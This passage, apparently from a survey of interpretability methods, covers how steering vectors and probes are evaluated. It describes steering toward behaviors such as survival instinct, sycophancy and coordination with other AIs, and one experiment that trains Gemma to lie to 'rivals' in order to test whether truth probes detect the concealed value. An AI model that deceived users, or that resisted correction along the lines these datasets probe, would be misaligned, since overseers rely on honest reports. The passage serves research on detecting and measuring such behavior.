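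Judge models make mistakes too. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of whether safety training suppresses cultural knowledge, used phrase matching and a small judge model to detect refusals. After human reviewers checked a sample, the researchers screened all 218,901 answers the judge had labeled as refusals and flagged 36.5% as probably not genuine refusals. The errors came mainly from one or two models that wrote long, hedged, off-topic answers. For one of them, FANAR-1.9B, the study's main effect shrank from 20.5% to 1.9% after correction, while the results for most of the other 25 models barely changed. Researchers who compare models should therefore check the judge on each model separately, because an overall error rate doesn't show which models the errors come from.

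### Patching with more than one answer token

Patching experiments can also score several tokens at once. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, describes two methods, both based on KL divergence. Let $P$ be the original model's distribution and $P'$ the distribution after an intervention. For a prompt $p$ and an expected answer $t_1^*, \dots, t_n^*$, next-token patching adds up the divergence at each position:

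$$\text{next-token} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(t_i \mid p, t_{<i}^*) \parallel P'(t_i \mid p, t_{<i}^*)\big)$$

Here $t_{<i}^*$ is the part of the expected answer before position $i$. The score assumes that the model has written the expected answer up to that point, whether or not it would have. Joint-token patching instead compares the distributions over whole answers. This is equivalent to averaging over the answers that the original model would write:

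$$\text{joint-token} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{t_{<i} \sim P}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(t_i \mid p, t_{<i}) \parallel P'(t_i \mid p, t_{<i})\big)\Big]$$

For example, suppose the expected answer is two tokens long and starts with "Yes", but the model starts with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Yes" 10% of the time. If an ablation changes only the distribution over the token after "Sure", with a divergence of 0.5 nats, the next-token score is zero because it doesn't measure what follows "Sure". The joint-token score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 nats. If the ablation instead changes only the distribution over the token after "Yes", again by 0.5 nats, the next-token score is 0.5 nats and the joint-token score is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 nats.

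Next-token patching takes much less computation than exact joint-token scoring. Since the expected answer is fixed, one pass through the patched model gives the distributions at every position. An exact joint-token score for two tokens needs a separate second-token distribution for every possible first token, or about 50,000 distributions in GPT-2. A score for three tokens also needs a third-token distribution for every possible pair of first and second tokens, or about 2.5 billion more.

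Researchers would have to estimate the joint-token score from a sample of answers. The original model generates these answers, so researchers can sample them once and reuse them for every component they patch. With 20 sampled answers, each patch takes about 20 times as many passes as next-token patching with one expected answer. A small sample can miss an opening that is rare but strongly affected by the patch.

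The most direct option is to let the patched model write its answer and have a judge score it, but this is usually too slow to repeat for every component and prompt. Researchers also can't easily use gradient-based shortcuts such as attribution patching, because choosing a token is a discrete step with no useful gradient. Sun used next-token patching with one of these shortcuts to study addition in Gemma-2-2B, which has more than 79,000 connections.

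Addition suits next-token patching because each problem has one correct answer. A refusal can take many forms, so the researcher has to choose a reference refusal or sample several. Both of Sun's scores would also change a lot if a patch switched the model from "I can't help with that" to "I'm unable to help with that", even though the user would get the same refusal.

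## Testing whether steering changes behavior

Claims about steering vectors tend to concern the text users will read, for example that adding a vector makes a chatbot less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear). But researchers often test these claims by comparing the model's scores for two answer letters.

### From answer pairs to a steering score

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, usually called CAA, that many later studies reuse. It starts from multiple-choice questions in which one option shows a behavior and the other shows its opposite. For example, one question in the set for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, where option A is to consent and option B is not to.

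The researchers run the model on each question twice, once with "A" appended and once with "B", and save one layer's activation at the letter. If $h_i^+$ is the activation for the answer that shows the behavior and $h_i^-$ the activation for its opposite, the steering vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

The two prompts in a pair differ only in their last letter, so the subtraction cancels the topic and wording of the question but not the letter itself. Researchers therefore usually make A the answer that shows the behavior in about half the questions and B in the rest, so that the letters' contributions cancel in the average.

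To steer the model, they add $\alpha v$ to the same layer's activations at every position after the user's prompt. A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the behavior and a negative one should weaken it.

To score the effect, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, take new multiple-choice questions and end each prompt just before the answer letter. They then subtract the logit of the opposite answer's letter from that of the letter matching the behavior. They repeat this at seven values of $\alpha$ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line to the average differences. The slope is their measure of steerability, so a steerability of 2 means that raising $\alpha$ by one raises the average logit difference by 2.

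An average slope can hide opposite effects on different questions. If the slope is +3 on half the questions and −1 on the other half, the average is +1, even though the vector pushes half the answers in the wrong direction. Tan and colleagues found wide variation of this kind across 40 datasets, and in several of them almost half the questions moved the wrong way. On many datasets the effect also depended on whether the matching answer was A or B, although the researchers had balanced the letters when they built the vectors. Balancing removes the letters' average contribution from the vector, but the model may still respond to the vector more strongly when the matching answer is one letter than when it is the other.

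### The case for scoring answer options

Steering experiments require a lot of searching, because the best layer and strength differ between behaviors and models. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried 22 layers at five strengths each, or 110 settings for each behavior in each model. Testing all 110 on 50 questions takes 5,500 quick forward passes if the questions are multiple choice, or 5,500 written answers to grade if they are open-ended.

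Tan and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended generation is what ultimately matters, but they consider it hard to measure objectively. Multiple-choice questions make it clear which answer shows the behavior. In their prompts, "A" and "B" also consistently had the two highest logits, so the researchers were at least comparing answers the model was likely to give.

They also relied on earlier reports that a model's multiple-choice and open-ended tendencies generally correlate, and that an answer beginning with a letter usually continues in line with that letter. The point about letters is weaker support than it may seem, because an open question gives the model no letters to choose from.

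In the original CAA paper, one of those earlier reports, Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate written answers from 1 to 10 and found that steering moved the ratings in the intended direction for all seven behaviors they tested. The probabilities the model gave to answer options didn't always move the same way. In Llama 2 13B, subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic option from 0.63 to 0.56, as intended, but adding the vector also lowered it, to 0.60.

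*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compares four ways of computing a steering vector, using a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. CAA's average of differences ranked first for all seven behaviors when tested on answer options, and for four of them when GPT-4 rated written answers. For the other three, a vector taken from a trained classifier ranked first and CAA ranked second. The table shows the gap between positive and negative steering for these two methods.

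| Behavior | Answer options: CAA | Answer options: classifier | Written answers: CAA | Written answers: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 55 points | 20 points | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Corrigibility | 61 points | 42 points | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 33 points | 17 points | 2.66 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 64 points | 30 points | 0.40 | 0.00 |
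| Self-awareness | 50 points | 23 points | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Survival instinct | 40 points | 9 points | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 36 points | 20 points | 0.44 | 2.52 |

The methods rank similarly in the two settings, but the sizes of their effects differ. CAA's largest effect on answer options was for refusal, where it moved the written answers by only 0.40 on a ten-point scale. Its smallest effect on answer options was for one-boxing, where it moved the written answers the most.

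Some of this mismatch may come from the setup. Im and Li tuned the steering strength for the multiple-choice tests, up to 3 in either direction, but used only 1 and −1 for the written answers. They also built separate vectors for the written tests, using full answers instead of letters. Their results are decent evidence that multiple-choice tests can help researchers choose between steering methods, but Im and Li didn't test whether a vector built from letters changes what the model writes.

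### Four properties of a sound evaluation

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, blamed the field's inconsistent results on the lack of a standard evaluation. They proposed that a sound one should have four properties:

1. It tests the model in an open-ended setting, similar to the one where people will use it.
2. It takes account of how confident the model is in the tokens it produces.
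3. It allows researchers to compare results across behaviors.
4. It includes an informative baseline, such as the unsteered model.

They use a CAA vector for corrigibility to illustrate the need for open-ended tests. When they asked the steered model to authorize a more formal tone and gave it two options, it chose to authorize the change. When they asked the same question without options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorization. This single example doesn't show how often the two formats give different results.

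Judging steering only by the text a model writes can miss changes in the model's confidence. In one experiment, a model steered toward short-sighted choices had to complete a sentence about whether to take a new car now or wait a year for a better one. It wrote "latter", choosing to wait, so the steering appeared to have failed. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and "immediate" wasn't among the unsteered model's ten most likely tokens. With sampling, the steered model would often have chosen to take the car now.

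Some otherwise sensible metrics can't be used to compare different behaviors. Earlier researchers measured steering toward weddings by counting words such as "bride" and "groom", but no similar word list exists for corrigibility. Most existing metrics already included a baseline.

Pres and colleagues then tested published methods on Llama 2 7B Chat. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, GPT-4 wrote one answer that showed the behavior and one that showed its opposite. The researchers measured how steering changed each answer's log-likelihood, after rescaling the values to make runs comparable. The table covers the quarter of answers in each group on which the unsteered model was furthest from the desired preference. Higher numbers are better in both columns.

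| Method and target | Increase for matching answers | Decrease for opposite answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention, truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, less hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA, more hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| CAA, corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, short-sightedness | −0.02 | 0.05 |

Inference-time intervention, which adjusts selected attention heads, worked in both directions. The CAA vector for short-sightedness made both kinds of answer less likely, including the short-sighted ones it was meant to promote. The corrigibility vector had erratic effects. Pres and colleagues concluded that some interventions, including CAA, were less effective than earlier work had reported.

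Their metric is still a proxy because it measures the likelihood of answers that GPT-4 wrote. They acknowledge that Llama 2 might never write anything similar. Differences of a few hundredths on 50 prompts could also be noise. The results suggest that gains on letters may not extend to whole sentences, but they are weaker evidence of what the steered model would write.

Papers differ on how researchers usually evaluate steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that they still mostly use multiple-choice questions. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), published three months later, calls open-ended generation scored by a judge model the standard setting, and adds a multiple-choice test partly to avoid depending on the judge.

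### A test of the same vectors in both settings

In November 2026, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reported tests of CAA on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The study covers seven behaviors: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AIs. Raj chose and tested each intervention in four steps:

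1. Build a vector at every layer, and rescale the vectors so that all seven behaviors have vectors of the same length within a layer.
2. Choose the layer where steering in both directions has the largest effect on a set of validation questions. The score is the matching option's share of the two options' combined probability.
3. Choose the strength with the largest effect that keeps the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.
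4. Freeze these choices and test them on new questions.

This produced 109 distinct interventions. On average, steering shifted the two-option probability in the intended direction by 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the new ones, or about 12 percentage points. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.945, where 1 means that both sets rank the interventions in the same order.

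The correlation shows that the measurement is repeatable. The 109 interventions aren't independent, since many use the same vector at different strengths, but the averages also agree closely. However, both sets of questions use the same format and score, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the model writes different answers.

Side effects were less predictable. With the 3-point budget, 55 interventions had a nonzero strength, and 40 of them passed both the behavior test and the benchmark test on new data. Accuracy on a set of school math problems, which wasn't among the protected benchmarks, fell by an average of 10 points, though only 14 of 56 conditions individually showed a clear decline.

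### What the control vectors rule out

Any large enough disturbance might move a score. Raj therefore compared each intervention with 20 control vectors of each of three kinds:

- **Matched by size:** a random direction with the same length as the CAA vector.
- **Shuffled labels:** a vector from the same pairs of answers, but with the positive and negative labels swapped in a random half or so of the pairs. It also has the same length as the CAA vector.
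- **Matched by KL divergence:** a random direction, scaled until it disturbed the model's next-token distribution about as much as the CAA vector did on 48 prompts about the six other behaviors.

Later layers may barely respond to a random direction, so a random vector of the same length as the steering vector can still be a much weaker intervention. The KL control addresses this weakness in the size control by matching the KL divergence on unrelated prompts to within 10%, which makes the general disruption similar.

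| Control | Interventions that beat at least 97.5% of their controls |
|---|---|
| Matched by size | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | 79 of 109 |
| Matched by KL divergence | 92 of 109 |

The average effect of each kind of control was below 0.005, compared with 0.124 for CAA. The weaker result against shuffled labels probably reflects how Raj built those vectors. If every pair gave exactly the same difference $d$, a shuffled average would be a positive or negative multiple of $d$. After rescaling, each control would steer as strongly as the real vector, in one direction or the other, and the effects would average zero. Real differences vary between pairs, so this only partly applies to Raj's controls. Raj treats the percentiles as descriptive, because 20 controls are too few to estimate a 97.5th percentile well.

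The controls are good evidence that the effect on answer options comes from the learned direction and not from general disruption. But Raj ran them only on answer options, so they don't show what caused any change in the written answers.

### What the steered models wrote

For the written test, each model answered 24 prompts for each of three behaviors, with negative steering, no steering and positive steering. Raj used the interventions chosen under the 3-point budget. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behavior, with the model and condition hidden.

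| Behavior | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy rose when Raj added its vector and fell when Raj subtracted it. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusals, but adding it didn't increase them. Hallucination rose slightly whether Raj added or subtracted its vector.

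The hallucination vectors had worked much better when the model chose among answer options. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, they moved the answers in the intended direction in seven of eight tests. The effect mostly carried over to a new dataset, but it did not carry over when the model had to write its own answers.

One possible explanation is that steering in either direction damages the text and the judge scores the damage as hallucination. Hundia and colleagues measure fluency separately because a judge can mistake nonsense for hallucination. Running the KL-matched control vectors on the written prompts would help test this explanation. If they raised the hallucination score by as much as the learned direction did, little of the increase would be specific to that direction.

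The success with sycophancy would also have been hard to predict from answer options. When Raj built separate sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and about language research, adding them raised the two-option score by at most 0.03 in any of eight tests on the same subject. The score may have had little room to rise, since the unsteered Llama 3.1 already chose the sycophantic option 86% of the time in Hundia and colleagues' tests. A written answer can still become more flattering even when the model already agrees with the user.

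Some steered answers never ended. If an answer reached the limit of 2,056 tokens, Raj reran it with a limit of 4,096. If it still didn't finish, he dropped that prompt's answers for all three conditions. This removed 12 of 288 sets of answers, all 12 from Llama 3.1. Negative refusal steering caused seven and positive hallucination steering caused five, out of 24 prompts each. The averages therefore leave out the cases where steering did the most obvious damage.

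A multiple-choice test can't detect this problem because it measures a single prediction. In a long answer, the software adds the vector at every new token, so small disturbances can build up.

The written test covers only three of the seven behaviors, and Raj didn't check the judge's scores against human ratings. The missing check matters most for small differences, such as 2.62 against 2.51 for refusal. Judge errors are less likely to explain the 1.42-point change in the average sycophancy score between negative and positive steering.

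### Judges checked against people, and vectors that follow letters

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested three published CAA vectors on Llama 2 7B and 13B. Three judge models scored 918 written answers, and the researchers used the median score. Human reviewers scored 180 of the answers without knowing which condition each came from, and their scores correlated with the judges' at 0.927.

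Positive steering for hallucination raised the score on both answer options and written answers. The refusal vector produced a large gain on answer options but no increase in written refusals (−0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector lowered the score on answer options by 0.48 but raised sycophancy in written answers by 1.11 (0.57 to 1.75). A researcher who selected vectors by their effect on answer options would have kept the refusal vector and discarded the sycophancy vector, and both decisions would have been wrong for written answers.

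The refusal and sycophancy results agree with Raj's for positive steering, so judge error is a less likely explanation. The two studies aren't fully independent, since both use CAA's datasets and include Llama 2 7B.

Gao and colleagues also found that a vector can score well by promoting an answer's letter rather than its meaning. They built vectors from questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting, always with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. A vector that promotes the meaning "expected" should favor whichever letter now stands for it, while one that promotes the letter C should keep favoring C.

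With the original assignment of letters to meanings, steering added 4.63 to the gap between the target answer's score and the score of the answer it steered away from. (The scores are log-likelihoods, averaged over four models, with the effect of random vectors subtracted.) After the researchers changed the assignment to A for normal, B for expected and C for taboo, steering still widened the gap between the original letters by 3.07, but it narrowed the gap between the original meanings by 0.97. Across all five reassignments, steering changed the gap between letters by 3.00 to 4.13 and the gap between meanings by −0.97 to 2.18.

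Subtracting the effect of random vectors doesn't fix this problem, because the vector does encode an answer letter. When the researchers extracted the vectors at the end of the scenario, before the model had processed the answer options, the effect on the letters almost disappeared.

This is close to a worst case for CAA, because the letters always had the same meanings when the researchers built the vectors. Balanced datasets avoid most of the problem. If the matching answer is A in half the questions and B in the rest, a vector that only promotes A doesn't increase the number of matching answers on average. The result also depends on the task. On a dataset of moral judgments, the vectors followed the meanings more than the letters under all five reassignments.

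### Vectors built from written answers

The failures described so far involve vectors built from answer letters, but researchers can also build vectors from text. Hundia and colleagues instructed three models to show a behavior or its opposite, averaged the activations over each full response, and subtracted one average from the other. They discarded settings that produced too many incoherent answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, their judge's hallucination score rose from 0.28 to 0.96 in Gemma 2 9B and from 0.26 to 0.98 in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering can therefore change written answers substantially, but these experiments used strengths of up to 10 and only positive steering, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over Raj's results comes from building the vectors from text.

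They also tested whether two shortcuts developed on answer options work for written answers. One chooses a layer by how well it separates the activations of positive and negative training examples. Trying only the three layers with the best separation achieved a median of 97% of the best possible improvement on answer options. On written answers, the median was 90% to 100%, depending on how they built the vector.

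The other shortcut uses the activations from a single answer to predict whether steering worked on it. On answer options, the predictions correlated with the actual outcomes at 0.92 to 1.00 for three of the five behaviors. On written answers, the results varied widely between behaviors and models. Tests on answer options were therefore useful for choosing a layer, but they were not a reliable way to tell whether researchers could predict individual successes on written answers.

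Even a test on written answers may not predict how steering works in another writing task. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built 36 vectors for writing preferences, such as a formal tone, rhymes or emojis. They tuned the vectors on short questions like those they had used to build them, such as how to improve at public speaking, then applied them while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries and emails.

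Many preferences came through less strongly in the new tasks, more often in summaries than in emails. Second-person narration and the use of headers transferred poorly in both models, while the style of a tweet became much stronger. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that some styles are unnatural in a summary, and that the vectors may capture aspects of a style specific to the original task.

The change of judge complicates this comparison. GPT-4.1-mini scored the short answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. A preference could appear to transfer badly because GPT-4o scores it more strictly. Having both judges score both sets of outputs would show how much of the drop comes from the judge.

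## What probe accuracy shows about behavior

Researchers often rely on a probe before they steer a model. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, for example, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) wanted language models to acknowledge hints in a prompt that might have influenced their answers. They trained a probe at every layer to predict whether the model would mention the hint, then steered at the layer where the probe scored highest. This assumes that the layer where a property is easiest to read is also a good place to change it, and they acknowledge that probe accuracy is a weak criterion for choosing a layer.

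A property can be readable, used, or steerable, and these are easy to confuse. It is readable if a probe can predict it from the activations. The model uses it if later layers would produce a different output without it. It is steerable if changing it in the activations changes the behavior as intended. For example, a probe could predict the prompt's language from a model's activations, and the model could rely on that information to choose words, yet still write gibberish when a researcher adds a vector for French. The prompt's language would then be readable and used, but not steerable with that vector.

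### Control tasks

High accuracy can be weak evidence even that a property is readable. Suppose the activations do little more than identify the current word. A flexible probe can then memorize that "dog" is a noun and "quickly" an adverb, and score well on parts of speech although the model has worked out nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how well a probe can memorize:

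1. Take the real task, such as labeling each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech.
2. Give every distinct word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, drawing common labels more often.
3. Relabel the text so that a word has the same random label wherever it occurs, whatever the context.
4. Train the same type of probe on the same activations to predict the random labels.
5. Subtract the accuracy on the random labels from the accuracy on the real ones. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

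The random labels follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can learn them only word by word. Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

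The three probes have nearly the same accuracy. But the larger network learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the network widened the gap between its accuracy on real and random labels, while barely lowering its accuracy on the real ones. Dropout, the most common way of constraining such probes, didn't reliably widen the gap.

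Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can memorize more easily on the first layer because word identity is easier to read from it.

Their explanation implies that accuracy on random labels depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used this point to object to control tasks. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the paper. The paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already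 has the activations. This measure reflects both the effort of learning the task and the final accuracy, and it depends less on how researchers configure the probe.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using only position information. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among activations from the same position and trains control probes on them. All 50 real probes at the main layers beat their controls, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

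### Amnesic probing

A probe can pass a control task and still read something that the model ignores. To test for use, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from the activations and checked whether the model got worse at its job:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier reads. For one direction $w$ of length one, this means replacing each activation $h$ with $h - (w \cdot h)\,w$.
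3. Train a new classifier on what remains and remove its directions too. Repeat until a classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the remaining activations to the rest of the model and measure how its predictions change.

Removing many directions does damage regardless of what they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, a 2018 model that predicts words from their context. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

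| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
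| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much removing information would hurt word prediction. Probes located the start and end of phrases far more accurately than guessing, which is right about 59% of the time, but removing that information didn't hurt word prediction. Removing information about grammatical relations hurt it the most, even though the probe for those relations was the least accurate.

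That largest drop is also the hardest to interpret, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions leaves almost nothing, and removing random directions was nearly as destructive. The evidence for fine-grained parts of speech is much stronger, since removing that property's directions lowered accuracy by 44 points more than removing random ones. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the removed labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%, so removing the directions for grammatical relations had evidently destroyed other information too.

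The finding about phrases comes from an experiment in which BERT's input included the words it was predicting. When the researchers hid those words, as in BERT's training, removing the directions for phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. The method also tests only whether BERT uses information from a given layer onward, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needed them by the last.

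### Removing only one direction

Elazar and colleagues removed directions until no linear classifier could detect the property. A common shortcut is to remove only the original probe's direction. If the model's accuracy falls, researchers conclude that it used the property, and if accuracy doesn't change, that it didn't.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why removing the direction a probe reads and checking the model's behavior doesn't establish whether the information is gone or whether the model depends on it. Suppose the activation holds the same value twice, $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second copy. If later layers read the first copy, the model fails even though the information is still there. If they read the second, the model's behavior doesn't change even though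 it depends on $y$.

Jiang tested probes on small models trained to track something through a sequence, such as how deeply a bracket is nested. In the first layer of a transformer trained on brackets, a probe read the depth perfectly. Removing the probe's direction from the activations reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, but a retrained probe still read the depth perfectly. The drop shows that later layers respond to this direction, but not that the model would fail without the depth information, since that information was still in the activations.

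Removing only a probe's direction can also understate how much a model relies on the information the probe detects. In a pretrained model called Mamba, fine-tuned to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones, removing that direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. Removing directions until no linear probe worked eliminated almost all of the model's accuracy. Across the two pretrained models, this fuller removal lowered relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 3%.

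Mamba's drop was tiny partly because removing the probe's direction barely changed the model's activations. Researchers often rescale each dimension of the activations before they train a probe. Converting the probe's direction back to the original scale gives more weight to dimensions that barely vary. Mamba's activations varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one.

### A truth probe that fails in a new context

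A probe can also detect something that merely coincides with its target. In lie detection, this means that a truth probe that stops working doesn't necessarily show that the model has learned to hide what it knows. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, constructed an example where that inference would be wrong.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on prompts that state a secret value, 0 or 1, and in which the user introduces themselves as an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model was rewarded for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it gave a false answer on every rival trial tested. A probe trained to read the true value on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials in the last layer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

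A probe with an AUROC near zero has information about the label, because it ranks the cases almost perfectly but backwards. On ally trials, the true value and the answer the model is expected to give are always the same, so training on these trials doesn't determine which of them the probe reads. On rival trials the two are opposites, so swapping the labels turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1 - a$, and the probe that scores 0.006 for the truth scores 0.994 for the expected answer.

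The probe trained on both contexts also had about twice as many examples, so it is unclear how much of its advantage comes from separating the two labels. Because the prompt states the secret value, that probe may also be reading a retained copy of the prompt. Jayabahu claims only that the true value remains readable, and the experiment shows this.

Retraining a probe for each condition can create a similar false alarm. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 system prompts without changing its weights. Probes retrained on each prompt's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which made it look as if some prompts caused the model to suppress the truth. But a single probe trained on another prompt and not retrained scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one prompt, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials.

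### Do better probes find better places to intervene?

Studies from 2026 have tested whether probe accuracy is a good guide to steering by comparing probe scores with responses to intervention across layers, questions and models. The results are mixed.

*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) compares layers in three speech recognition models that make more transcription errors for some groups of speakers than for others. The researchers trained probes to identify a speaker's sex or gender, age or accent, then steered recordings from a group with more errors toward one with fewer. In Whisper, the rank correlation between a layer's probe accuracy for sex or gender and the best improvement from steering there was 0.004. The probe worked best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.643, and the probe worked best at layer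 13 and steering at layer 12. Probe accuracy could therefore have helped in choosing which layer to steer for age in HuBERT, but not for sex or gender in Whisper.

Steering a speech model can change later probes' readings without improving its transcripts. In one test on Wav2Vec2, steering recordings of men in the direction that a probe associated with women raised the share that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8.09% to 99.87%, but the word error rate went from 36.76% to 36.88%. By the last layer, the probe classified 39.7% of the unsteered recordings and 40.6% of the steered ones as female, so later layers had undone nearly all of the change. The largest improvement in transcripts came with a much smaller shift in the probe's readings, from 2.8% to 47.2%. In that test, steering lowered HuBERT's error rate for native Spanish speakers from 12.0% to 11.3%, based on 36 recordings.

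A probe can also perform well at the layer where an intervention has the largest effect without distinguishing that layer from others. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), an intervention on Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text, had its largest effect at layer 5. The probe had perfect accuracy at that layer, but it was informative at every layer from 0 to 15.

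*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts but got wrong in another attempt after a long chain of reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, but always guessing the more common type would be right 66.7% of the time. The abstract reports the 71.6% as balanced accuracy, while the detailed results put balanced accuracy at 62.3%. The probe found only 34% of the errors it was meant to detect.

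Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model toward correct answers on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably helped. A typical targeted version changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 2.4. For individual questions, the correlation between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering was −0.002, so the probe's confidence didn't predict which questions steering would help. The vectors were strong enough to change 38% to 56% of the answers in the runs where Liu compared the full text, but the changes didn't make the answers more accurate.

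A related probe was still useful for deciding which answers to trust, which requires only a signal the probe can read. Keeping the 60% of answers it rated most reliable raised test-set accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%.

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) compared how often models switched from a correct trivia answer to a wrong one after an objection. For each model, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation before the model held firm from the average before it gave way. They decided in advance that this direction would need an AUROC of at least 0.70 on held-out questions. In three models, they then removed the direction at every layer and repeated the conversations with new questions.

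| Model | AUROC | Switched to a wrong answer | Change after removal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 points | −5.9 to 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 points | −2.0 to 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Removing the two directions with lower scores had no detectable effect, while removing the one that scored 0.778 prevented about a quarter of the switches. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's score predicts whether removing it has an effect. They also point out that the direction in the smallest model was statistically significant, so anyone relying on significance alone would have reported it as a discovery.

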